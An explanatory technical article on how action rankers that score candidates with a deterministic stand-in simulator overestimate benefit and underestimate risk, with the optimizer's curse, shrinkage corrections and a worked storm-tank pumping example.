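# Ranking actions with a deterministic stand-in simulator: how predicted benefit and risk mislead

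## How an action ranker uses a simulator

An action ranker is a program that tries out possible actions in a simulator and ranks them from best to worst. It measures the benefit and harm in each action's simulated outcome and combines them into a score. Engineers have built action rankers for power grids, computer networks, industrial plants and software agents that use websites. The real system is the grid, plant or network on which someone will carry out the chosen action.

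The simulator is often a stand-in, a simplified program used in place of the real system or a faithful physical model of it. Many stand-ins are also deterministic, meaning that the same state and action always give the same single outcome. The inputs to a deterministic simulator can still be uncertain, as Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) note in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, in a footnote about their power-grid control-room assistant.

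### The loop

Take a pumping station that drains a town's storm tank. The station is invented, and it will serve as the example throughout. A ranker for it would go round a loop like this one every few minutes:

1. Read the state: the tank level, the condition of the pumps, the electricity price, the rainfall forecast.
2. List the candidate actions, such as pumping now or waiting for cheaper electricity.
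3. Simulate each candidate. The program copies the current state into the stand-in, applies one action and runs the copy forward, then returns to the same starting state for the next action.
4. Compute the predicted benefit and the predicted risk, which are the gain and the harm that the stand-in reports for that action.
5. Score each action by combining the two numbers into one.
6. Recommend the action with the highest score.
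7. Wait for approval from the operator, the person who accepts or rejects the recommendation.
8. Act, and start again from the new state.

Real designs vary most at steps 2 and 7. In the driving-agent benchmark *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a language-model agent plans a day of trips around a simulated city and may submit up to four plans. The software simulates each plan to the end of the day in a forecast copy of the city, which contains only typical traffic, service forecasts and incidents the agent has already seen. The software then recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day, which the agent may override. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a loop for industrial plants that filters moves more than it ranks them. A language model proposes a control move, a simulated copy of the plant runs it, and a checker compares the result with the plant's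 limits. If the move fails, it goes back to the language model with the reasons. If no move passes within a fixed number of attempts, a conservative fallback policy or a human operator takes over.

Systems differ in how much human approval they require before an action is taken. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room, which offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and lets them choose. At the other extreme, some systems act on the real device based on the score, without human approval.

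### The score

The common rule subtracts a weighted risk from the benefit:

score(a) = B(a) − λ · R(a)

The ranker scores each action a as B(a) − λR(a), where B(a) is the action's predicted benefit, R(a) is its predicted risk, and λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much benefit one unit of risk cancels. Suppose one action has benefit 0.9 and risk 0.4, and another has benefit 0.7 and risk 0.1. The first scores higher when λ = 0.5 (0.70 to 0.65), but the second scores higher when λ = 1 (0.60 to 0.50), so whoever sets λ makes part of the decision before the simulator runs.

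*Agentic Router* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to network switches that administrators control by typed commands. For each request, a language model writes five candidate commands, and a smaller model predicts one consequence of each. Two scoring functions convert that consequence into expected progress on the task and operational risk, which here means irreversible or highly disruptive changes to the network. The software subtracts λ times the risk from the progress and executes the command with the highest result. The paper describes no human approval step. Its example of a risky command is one that resets every connection to neighbouring routers when only one needs repair, which may fix the faulty connection but can also cut off traffic that was flowing normally. The scoring functions started from 300 records of past commands that people had labelled by hand for utility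 and risk. *Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) uses the same subtraction to choose among online tools.

Chen and colleagues also split the chance of success into two factors:

P(top action works) = P(the list contains a working action) × P(the top action works, given that the list contains one)

If 90% of candidate lists contain a working action, and the ranker puts a working action first in 80% of those lists, the top-ranked action works 72% of the time. A better simulator can raise only the 80% figure, because the ranker can't choose an action that isn't on the list.

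The pumping station's tank overflows if the water rises above 100 cm. The stand-in takes one rainfall forecast and returns one saving and one peak level for each of four actions. R is 1 if the predicted peak exceeds 100 cm and 0 otherwise, and λ is 50, the cost of an overflow in the same units as the savings.

| Action | Predicted saving | Predicted peak level | Penalty | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
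| A: delay pumping | 10 | 99 cm | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| B: pump partly | 8 | 90 cm | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| C: pump now | 5 | 80 cm | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D: divert through an old culvert | 11 | 70 cm | 0 | 11 | 1 |

The order is D, A, B, C. Every predicted peak is below the limit, so the penalty is zero in all four rows and the actions are ranked only by saving. Delaying the pumps, which leaves a margin of one centimetre, gets the same zero penalty as the diversion, which leaves thirty.

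### Kinds of stand-in

The simplest stand-in is a rule table. In one of their two case studies, Vyas and Mercangöz list a plant's states and the states that may follow each one, and they call this table the "complete world model". To simulate a recovery plan, the program checks that the table allows each proposed step. Larger rule sets are written as ordinary program code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulators that describe their outcomes as text, recommends code wherever the environment's rules are fixed and can be written down. People can inspect such a simulator and replay its runs exactly, but they have to build a new one for each environment.

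Linearised physics keeps the real equations but replaces curves with straight lines. Grid engineers do this with the "DC approximation", which ignores energy losses, variations in voltage and reactive power (the part of the power that oscillates back and forth without doing work). Flows then respond in proportion to changes. If line e carries a flow f_e and goes out of service, the new flow on another line ℓ is

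f_ℓ(new) = f_ℓ + L · f_e

where L is a factor that depends on the layout of the network. With L = 0.3 and 100 megawatts on the lost line, the other line picks up 30 megawatts.

One multiplication takes almost no time, so a program can screen many options this way. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) use the linear factors to propose actions for a simulated 118-bus grid, then rank the candidates with a fuller model of alternating-current flow. The fuller model has better equations, but it is still deterministic. It uses a single forecast of demand and renewable output and leaves out the random line outages that the controller will face.

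A learned model is a program that engineers fit to records of states, actions and outcomes. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) uses one to choose remedies when failures threaten to spread through a grid. In one highly stressed case, the model overestimated the absolute risk but still ranked the right action first, which was to reconnect a particular line. Doing nothing led to cascading failure, as did each of six changes to generator output. Ranking depends more on the order of the actions than on their exact values, so a stand-in with wrong numbers can still be useful, although a single favourable case does not show how often that happens.

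Developers can also use a language model to predict what would happen next. Its answers normally vary, but a ranker that takes only one per action is using the model as a deterministic stand-in. Li and colleagues suggest using language models where nobody can write out the rules, as with everyday behaviour or the long tail of websites. They cite single-step accuracy of about 99% in structured text environments for models trained on the task. Models without that training score above 75% at identifying the next state but rarely reach 65% on whole procedures.

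A language model's predictions of physical quantities can go wrong faster than that. Vyas and Mercangöz compared a language model's temperature predictions for a small heater with the solution of the heater's equations. The gap was 0.09 kelvin after 3 seconds and 3.31 kelvin after 30. Between those two times, the temperature rose by about half a degree according to the equations and by 3.7 degrees according to the language model. The causes they identify include neglected heat losses and an attempt to cover the whole period in one calculation step. They ran the tests in 2025 with models that are now several generations old, so the size of the error is probably out of date.

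### Why use a stand-in at all

An action ranker may use a stand-in simulator to save time or money. The grid controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, on a grid that needs a decision every five minutes. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) has an agent use simulated replies to revise its sequence of calls to outside software, which avoids the cost of real execution.

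An agent can also use a simulator to avoid the harm that trial and error can do. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gives the example of someone locked in a room who can either break down a metal door or crawl into an air vent, and cannot undo either choice. A simulator lets them try both before acting. For the same reason, *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) simulates each candidate click one step ahead, because a web agent may press a button with irreversible effects.

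A deterministic simulator lets researchers repeat an experiment exactly. Vyas and Mercangöz wrote one after finding that room conditions and uneven starting temperatures made their runs on physical heaters hard to reproduce. This is sensible for comparing two controllers, but it removes some of the variation that a controller meets on real equipment. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation on language-model agents in factories, Xia (2026) lists dependence on precise digital representations among the limits of the approach, along with the continuing need for people to step in where safety is at stake.

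### What "risk" means when there is one future

When a simulator returns only one future per action, designers cannot count how often an action leads to a bad outcome, so they have to get the risk term in one of several other ways.

Some action rankers check whether the simulated outcome crosses a limit. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) treats a grid state as faulty if a voltage falls outside 0.95 to 1.05 times its nominal value, or if a line carries more than 100% of its rated load. The pumping station's overflow test also checks for a crossed limit.

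Others measure the distance to the limit. Krame Kadurha and colleagues divide the current on each line by the most it can carry, and use the highest ratio over the next ten minutes as one of their two measures of an action. A ratio of 0.99 then counts as worse than 0.70, while the yes-or-no test treats them the same.

Their other measure is a hand-set penalty of 200 times the square of each line's overload, so a line at 110% of its limit adds 200 × 0.1² = 2 to an action's total penalty. A line's penalty grows up to fourfold, in this case to 8, as the overload approaches the duration at which protective equipment disconnects the line. A line at 60% subtracts 0.4² = 0.16 from the total for its spare capacity. The designers chose these weights based on how much they want to avoid overloads, so the penalty doesn't measure how often overloads occur.

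The choice among these measures can change the ranking even when the stand-in simulator stays the same. If the pumping station's risk is the predicted peak divided by 100 cm and λ is 40, the scores become −29.6 for A, −28 for B, −27 for C and −17 for D. The diversion (D) still ranks first, but the order of the other three actions is reversed.

None of these quantities is a probability, but risk analysis defines risk partly by probability. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. It calls a list of scenarios and consequences without probabilities a "hazard", and a deterministic stand-in supplies one line of such a list for each action. The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the EU AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its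 severity. A risk score between 0 and 1 is a probability only if it matches how often actions go wrong, so that actions with a score of 0.2 go wrong about one time in five.

### Four ways for a stand-in to be wrong

Parameter error means that the stand-in has the right equations but the wrong numbers, such as a pump capacity measured when the pumps were new. Structural error means that the equations have the wrong form, as when the stand-in uses a constant pumping rate but the real rate falls as the pumps push against higher pressure. Missing randomness means that the real outcome varies from one occasion to the next, with heavier or lighter rain than forecast, while the stand-in returns a single outcome. An unmodelled risk is a way of causing harm for which the stand-in has no variable. For example, a program that computes only savings and a tank level cannot report damage anywhere else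 in the works.

Nuclear engineers use almost the same categories. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in its guidance on risk assessment, and treats the randomness of events separately. This matters in practice because the remedies differ. A new measurement can correct the pump capacity, but it will not give the rainfall forecast a range or add a missing variable to the program.

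## Why the top-ranked action usually disappoints

The ranker puts the pumping station's diversion first because its score of 11 is the highest of the four. A high score can come from a good action or from an error in that action's favour, and choosing the highest score tends to select for both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who always choose the action with the highest estimated value get less than the estimate on average, even if none of the estimates is biased.

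### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Each of n actions has a realised value μ_i, which is what the action is worth on average on the real system, benefit minus harm.
2. The analyst has an estimate V_i of each value, and the estimates are unbiased, so each action's error V_i − μ_i averages out to zero.
3. The analyst chooses the action with the highest estimate.

The conclusion is that the chosen action's estimate is too high on average. The average excess is the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen action and b the action that is truly best. Then

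V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left inequality holds because no action is worth more than b, and the right one because no estimate is higher than V_c. The error V_b − μ_b averages zero, since b is the same action whatever the errors are. The disappointment V_c − μ_c is never smaller than that error, so its average cannot be negative. The average is zero if one action is so much better than the rest that it always ranks first.

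The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed, independent or equal in size. Those assumptions matter only for working out how large the disappointment is.

### How large the disappointment is

In the simplest example, which Ben-Haim reprints from Smith and Winkler's paper, three actions are all worth exactly zero. The errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be negative as positive, so all three are negative one time in eight, and the highest is positive the other seven. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and because the chosen action is worth zero, the average disappointment is also 0.85. If the standard deviation were 2, the average disappointment would be 1.70.

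For n actions, the average winning estimate is

m_n = ∫ v · n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(v) dv

where f is the density of a single estimate and F(v) is the probability that an estimate falls below v. The product inside the integral is the density for one of the n estimates landing at v while the other n − 1 fall below it. The integral gives these values:

| Number of equally good actions | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
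|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

A longer list of candidates is more likely to contain an action that works, but it also makes the winner's predicted benefit more of an overestimate. Each added candidate increases the expected overestimate by less than the one before, though it never stops growing. If the pumping station's four actions were equally good and the stand-in's errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winning score would be about 2 too high on average.

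Equally good actions are the worst case, because even perfect estimates of their values would be equal. Smith and Winkler also considered three actions worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with standard normal errors. Their original figures for this case were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation model, and they published new ones in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years later, still reprint the old figures.

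| Gap Δ between neighbouring actions | Disappointment, 2006 figure | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

A gap of one standard deviation removes little more than a third of the disappointment, rather than the three-quarters implied by the old figures.

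The old figures turn out to match a different quantity, the winning estimate minus the value of the truly best action. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how companies pick winners from randomised experiments, connect the two quantities with an identity:

(V_c − μ_c) − (V_c − μ_b) = μ_b − μ_c

The right-hand side is the regret, the realised value of the best available action minus that of the chosen action. At Δ = 1 the average regret is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32. Someone who relies on the winning estimate gets 0.54 less than the forecast on average, and 0.32 of that shortfall comes from sometimes choosing the wrong action.

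There can also be disappointment without regret. When all three actions are worth zero, the disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is zero, since every choice is equally good. Gelman (2026), in a blog post titled *The optimizer's curse*, similarly describes the curse as an over-optimistic valuation and says the decision itself may be perfectly good.

### The same effect on predicted risk

Ranking actions by lowest predicted risk tends to favour those whose risk has been underestimated. The size of this effect is best known from finance. An investor wants to divide money among N assets so that the return varies as little as possible for a given expected gain. This requires the covariance matrix, a table of how much each asset's return varies and how closely each pair moves together. The investor estimates this matrix from T past observations, then picks the portfolio weights that minimise the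 estimated variance.

Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *Cleaning large correlation matrices*, derive what happens next. With q = N/T,

predicted variance = (1 − q) × true minimum

realised variance = true minimum / (1 − q)

The true minimum is the variance of the portfolio the investor would choose if they knew the covariances exactly. With 50 assets and 100 observations, q = 0.5, so the predicted variance is half the true minimum and the realised variance is twice it. The realised variance is therefore four times what the investor expects. If the best possible portfolio has a standard deviation of 10%, the investor expects 7.1% and gets 14.1%.

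The result holds for any true covariance matrix, but N and T must both be large, with N smaller than T. The observations must be independent draws from a process that does not change. The result also assumes that the investor can choose any weights that reach the target gain, including negative ones, and that the expected gains are unrelated to the pattern of covariances. Bun and colleagues say this last assumption may not be realistic.

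Pafka and Kondor (2002), in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, already found the same formulas for a simpler case and checked them by simulation. With 500 assets and 750 observations, the predicted standard deviation was 0.57 times the true minimum and the realised one was 1.74 times it, close to the 0.58 and 1.73 given by the formulas. They then took 400 large US stocks in four groups of 100, chose the weights using 600 days of returns, and tested them on another 600. Realised risk was 1.36 times predicted risk, compared with 1.20 in theory. When they assigned alternate days to the two sets instead, the ratio fell to 1.22, so most of the extra error probably came from changes in the market over time.

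Their other comparison shows that optimisation causes the bias. When they used estimated covariances from only 100 observations to measure the risk of a portfolio of 100 assets with equal fixed weights, the result averaged 1.00 times the true risk, give or take 0.07. With the same number of assets and observations, the formulas give an optimised portfolio a predicted risk of zero, while its realised risk grows without limit. With so many assets and so few observations, an optimiser can find a combination whose ups and downs happened to cancel in the records, but there is no reason to expect them to keep cancelling. According to *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (2025), the amount by which realised risk exceeds predicted risk depends on how much data went into the estimate, and the length of the holding period affects only the scatter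 around that amount.

The exact factors are specific to portfolios, but a similar comparison applies to any ranker that can adjust many settings at once. A program that sets 50 valves using a model fitted to 100 records can find many settings that look safe but aren't.

### What determinism changes

With a random simulator, some of the error comes from running too few simulations. *Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (Wu and Zhou, 2017) separates this from error in the simulator's inputs, such as a demand distribution estimated from limited data. More runs reduce only the first kind of error. If the estimated inputs are wrong enough to make a worse action look best, the ranker will choose it even with an infinite number of runs.

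A deterministic stand-in gives the same result on every run, so averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce its error. If the stand-in overestimates the diversion's saving by 3, the average of a thousand runs is also 3 too high, and the agreement between runs is no evidence that the estimate is right.

Repeating a run of a deterministic stand-in gives the same error, so "unbiased" has to mean that errors average to zero over something else, such as many decisions with different storms and tank levels, or the different stand-ins that engineers might have built from other records. For any single decision, the disappointment is a fixed amount that nobody knows in advance.

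Real measurements can reduce parameter error when they are available. Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song (2025), in *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty*, study cases where no more data can be collected. They report a set of actions that probably contains the best one, instead of a single action. They also point out that choosing the wrong family of distributions causes bias that more data won't remove.

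The same is true of structural error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a severe example in which the outcome depends on one setting between 0 and 1, which could be the speed of a pump that cuts out near its maximum. The outcome rises in a straight line to 100 at a setting of 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. Engineers observe every setting without noise and fit a straight line through the origin. The line fits very well, with a typical error of about 6 on a scale of 100. It predicts that full speed is best, with an outcome of 99.5, but the real outcome there is zero.

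Smith and Winkler's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the estimate at full speed is biased. Even so, choosing the highest prediction selects the one point where the line is badly wrong. Holding back part of the data to check the winner doesn't help, because a line fitted to the rest would be identical.

Bastani and colleagues also built an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They designed the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method, which uses fitted models both to choose assignments and to evaluate them, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The result shows that the usual method could not distinguish real gains from imaginary ones, though it doesn't show that the published gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues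 shared their criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates without relying on a model.

Bastani and colleagues looked at 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported an improvement from decisions optimised with an estimated model. All but two used a model to measure the improvement, and 35 used the same model that was used to choose the decisions. An action ranker also uses one model for both purposes when it shows an operator the predicted benefit of its top action.

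### When errors matter more or less

An error that is the same for every action does not change their ranking. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of a leaderboard where the same judges score every entry. If their bias raises all the scores equally, it cannot change the winner.

The disappointment is smaller when the actions' estimates share some of their error. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's error averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time, and its error averages zero. For normal errors with correlation ρ between every pair, the disappointment among equally good actions is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors, so a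 correlation of 0.75 halves it.

This helps users of a stand-in somewhat, because it runs all its candidates through the same equations and usually the same forecast. But an error that shifts a physical quantity equally for every action may shift their scores unequally. Suppose the pumping station's stand-in predicts every peak level 2 cm too low. The correct peaks are then 101, 92, 82 and 72 cm, and only the first, for delaying the pumps, is over the limit. That action's correct score is 10 − 50 = −40, which moves it from second place to last. A shared error leaves the ranking unchanged only if the score has no cut-off that one action crosses and another doesn't.

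Unequal errors do more harm than equal ones because they make the actions with the least accurate scores more likely to come top. Arbuzov considers an extreme case in which ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them. One bidder knows the exact value, and the others make independent errors that are as likely to be high as low. The well-informed bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens once in 512 auctions. Similarly, if a stand-in scored one of ten equally good actions perfectly and the other nine badly, the perfectly scored action would almost never come top.

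A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post by lukeprog, shows that such errors can also lead to a worse choice. In the example, ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of their contents. One box is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but the commenter labeled each one with 45 plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so five of them are higher than the accurate label. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than the estimate and 5 fewer than the accurately labeled box holds.

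The poorly estimated actions are often those that operators seldom use, because the stand-in's builders had few records to check the estimates against. Using the station's old culvert is a likely example.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what was known beforehand. Suppose that before the simulation, the value of an action follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². This is the prior. Suppose also that the stand-in's estimate V equals the true value μ plus a normal error with variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, so the probability of a value μ, given the estimate, is proportional to

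exp[ −(μ − m)² / 2τ² − (V − μ)² / 2σ² ]

The result is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak the two pulls balance:

(μ − m) / τ² = (V − μ) / σ²

Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

corrected estimate = m + w · (V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the reliability of the estimate, the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences between actions. The corrected value equals the estimate when w = 1 and the prior mean when w = 0, because the estimate is then uninformative. For values of w in between, the formula shrinks the estimate towards the prior mean.

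This correction removes the disappointment because the corrected estimates are right on average given the original estimates, which are available when the ranker chooses. The original estimates are right on average for a given true value, which is unknown at that point. Choosing the highest corrected estimate uses no further information, so it introduces no new bias, provided that the prior and the error variance are correct.

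If all the actions have the same prior mean and the same reliability, shrinking lowers the winner's forecast but doesn't change the ranking. Arbuzov's formula for the average overestimate is σ · m_n · √(1 − w), with m_n as before. For ten candidates, the overestimate is 0.69σ at a reliability of 0.8 and 1.09σ at 0.5. The lower forecast can still change the decision if the operator must compare the top action with something outside the list, such as the cost of sending a crew to carry it out.

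If the reliabilities differ, the order of the actions can change. Suppose savings at the pumping station have a prior mean of 7 and a variance of 4. For the three ordinary pumping actions, the stand-in's errors have a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the diversion, the error variance is 12, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25.

| Action | Original score | Reliability | Corrected score | New rank |
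|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delay pumping | 10 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 1 |
| B: pump partly | 8 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 3 |
| C: pump now | 5 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4 |
| D: divert through an old culvert | 11 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 2 |

Delayed pumping replaces the diversion in first place. The diversion would have stayed first with any reliability w above 0.6, where 7 + w · 4 equals 9.4. The correction applies only to the savings, so it does not address the one-centimetre margin on which delayed pumping depends.

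Shrinkage also works on estimated risk. Bun and colleagues solve a case in which the true covariance matrix comes from a known prior. For one version of that prior and N/T = 0.5, the best correction shrinks the estimated matrix halfway towards one in which all assets have equal variance and no correlation. With this correction, the predicted variance rises from 0.5 to 0.8 of the true minimum, and the realised variance falls from 2 to 1.25 times the true minimum. The forecast is more accurate and the portfolio is safer, although the prior here is correct by construction.

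Finding the prior is the hard part in practice, and Ben-Haim raises this as the main problem with the Bayesian remedy. In the example of the boxes of coins, changing only the prior's standard deviation can change which box ranks first. The random error on the nine unreliable labels has a variance of about 66. With a prior mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5, the label of 60 shrinks to about 49, so the exact box with 50 coins is the better choice. With a standard deviation of 10, the label shrinks only to about 54, and the unreliable box ranks first again.

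Past decisions are the best source, if someone has recorded both what the stand-in predicted and what happened. The outcomes give the prior mean and variance, and the gaps between prediction and outcome give the error variance. A ranker can also estimate the prior from the current candidates, which is called empirical Bayes. The station's four scores have a mean of 8.5 and a variance of 7. If the error variance is 3, real differences between actions account for the other 4, though four scores are far too few for a reliable figure. The remaining option is expert judgement, which may be needed anyway for unusual actions. Operators may avoid an action because it works badly, in which case its prior mean should be lower than the rest.

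The error variance is hard to estimate for a deterministic stand-in. A randomised experiment produces a standard error with each estimate, and a random simulator at least shows how much its runs vary, but a deterministic stand-in returns only the prediction. Working out how far to shrink its predictions requires comparing them with the real system.

Shrinkage removes the bias if the prior is correct, for the reason given above. If the prior is wrong, some of the bias can return, or the correction can overshoot and make good actions look mediocre. An objection in the comments on lukeprog's post, that shrinkage replaces one set of estimates with another that could have the same problem, therefore applies only when the prior is wrong.

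A correction can also improve the forecast without improving the choice. Berman and colleagues compared several methods on simulated experiments with two treatments. Cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and evaluates it on another, was best for forecasting the winner's value when the treatments were similar. Choosing the highest uncorrected estimate was best for minimising regret whenever the treatments differed. This fits the algebra, because the two treatments in their basic setup have equally variable outcomes, and shrinking equally reliable estimates towards a common mean does not change which is higher.

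## What is lost when the simulator returns a single future

Shrinking the savings moved delayed pumping into first place at the pumping station. Its predicted peak, based on one rainfall forecast, is 99 cm in a tank that overflows above 100 cm. The real peak may be 93 cm one week and 106 cm the next, and a ranker that receives only the 99 cm prediction cannot account for this variation.

A single future leaves out three kinds of information. It shows the outcome under average conditions, which can differ from the average outcome. It either contains a harm or doesn't, so it doesn't give the harm's probability. It also doesn't show how much data supports it, because it has the same form whether the stand-in simulator was built from a thousand similar records or none.

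### Average conditions and average outcomes

Suppose that with delayed pumping, half of all storms peak at 94 cm and the other half at 104 cm. The average peak is 99 cm, so a stand-in that simulates the average storm predicts no overflow. But half the storms exceed the 100 cm limit by 4 cm, so the average excess is 2 cm.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality. A function f is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a convex f and a random input X with mean μ,

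average of f(X) ≥ f(μ)

The proof takes one line. Draw a straight line that touches the graph at μ, with slope s. A convex graph never dips below such a line, so f(x) ≥ f(μ) + s(x − μ) for every x, and averaging both sides removes the last term because x − μ averages zero. The inequality points the other way for a concave function, whose graph bends downwards, and becomes an equality for a straight line. If the curve is smooth, the gap is roughly

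½ · f″(μ) · σ²

where f″ measures the curvature and σ is the standard deviation of the input. Doubling the scatter therefore makes the gap about four times as large.

Harm often grows faster as conditions worsen, and benefits often level off. The stand-in underestimates such convex harms and overestimates such concave benefits, so its predictions are too favourable in both cases. An action with a straight-line response has no such error, so it can be wrongly ranked below an action with a strongly curved response.

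The farmer's problem, a standard textbook example of planning under uncertainty, expresses the difference in money. A farmer has 500 acres for wheat, corn and sugar beets, and needs 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn as cattle feed. Surplus grain sells for less than the farmer would pay to buy it. Beets sell for $36 a ton up to a quota of 6,000 tons and for $10 a ton beyond it. Yields may be average, 20% above average or 20% below, each with probability one third, and the farmer must plant before knowing which.

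Planning for average yields gives 120 acres of wheat, 80 of corn and 300 of beets, with a predicted profit of $118,600. Planning for all three kinds of weather at once gives 170 acres of wheat, 80 of corn and 250 of beets.

| Weather | Profit of the plan for average yields | Profit of the plan for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $148,000 | $167,000 |
| Average | $118,600 | $109,350 |
| Bad | $55,120 | $48,820 |
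| Mean of the three | $107,240 | $108,390 |

The plan for average yields earns $11,360 a year less than predicted. Beets account for $10,400 of this because the plan fills the quota exactly when yields are average. The extra 1,200 tons in a good year bring in only $12,000, while the missing 1,200 tons in a bad year cost $43,200, and the $10,400 is the net loss averaged over the three cases. The other $960 comes from corn, which the farmer sells in good years and buys at a higher price in bad ones. Wheat doesn't add to the shortfall because the farm has a surplus in all three cases and sells it at one price, so profit from it changes linearly with yield.

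The forecast is too high even though the yields and prices are correct. This differs from the optimizer's curse, in which people choose a plan because an error made it look better than it is.

The difference between the two means, $1,150 a year, is called the value of the stochastic solution. It is the average gain from planning with the whole range of outcomes instead of with average inputs, and it is only about 1% of profit, a tenth of the error in the forecast. The better plan earns less in average and bad years and makes up for that in good years, so it isn't the more cautious plan. If the farmer could know the weather before planting, the mean profit would be $115,406 a year, $7,016 more than with the better plan.

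Averaging can also produce a future that never occurs. Developers often train learned simulators to minimise squared error, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of an agent on ice that may or may not fall. The learned model's prediction matches neither future and contains no fall.

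### A probability becomes a yes or a no

Suppose now that the station's real peak levels follow a normal distribution around the predicted level, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability of an overflow is the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than the margin. For delayed pumping, the margin is 1 cm, or 0.2 standard deviations, which gives a probability of 0.42. An overflow costs 50, so the action is worth on average

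10 − 50 × 0.42 = −11.0

| Action | Predicted peak | Stand-in's score | Probability of overflow | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delay pumping | 99 cm | 10 | 0.42 | −11.0 |
| B: pump partly | 90 cm | 8 | 0.023 | 6.9 |
| C: pump now | 80 cm | 5 | 0.00003 | 5.0 |

The stand-in ranked A above B, but A is the worst of the three actions, and choosing it instead of B costs 17.9 on average. This loss is the value of the stochastic solution here, and it is larger than the entire saving from any of the actions. The farmer lost far less because beet income changes gradually on either side of the quota, whereas the station pays the full 50 as soon as the water passes the limit.

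The diversion's margin is 30 cm, or six standard deviations, so scatter in the tank level doesn't change its score of 11. The calculation doesn't cover any other harm the diversion might do.

A small amount of scatter reverses the order of A and B. Delayed pumping keeps its lead only if the standard deviation is below about 0.6 cm. Replacing the yes-or-no test with the distance to the limit helps somewhat. With the risk measure and weight used earlier, the ranker put A last, as it should, but it also put C above B because it counted each centimetre of margin equally. The first 10 cm of margin below the limit reduce the probability of overflow from 0.5 to 0.023, and the next 10 cm can reduce it by at most another 0.023.

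The problem is worse when an optimiser can choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose the station could delay its pumps by any number of minutes, and each further centimetre of predicted peak saved another 0.2. The penalty is zero at every predicted level up to 100 cm, so the optimiser would lengthen the delay until the predicted peak was exactly 100 cm. If the scatter is symmetric, the real peak would then exceed 100 cm half the time. The saving would be 10.2 and the average overflow penalty 25, for a total of −14.8. This happens wherever the gain keeps rising up to a limit and the simulator predicts no harm until the plan crosses it.

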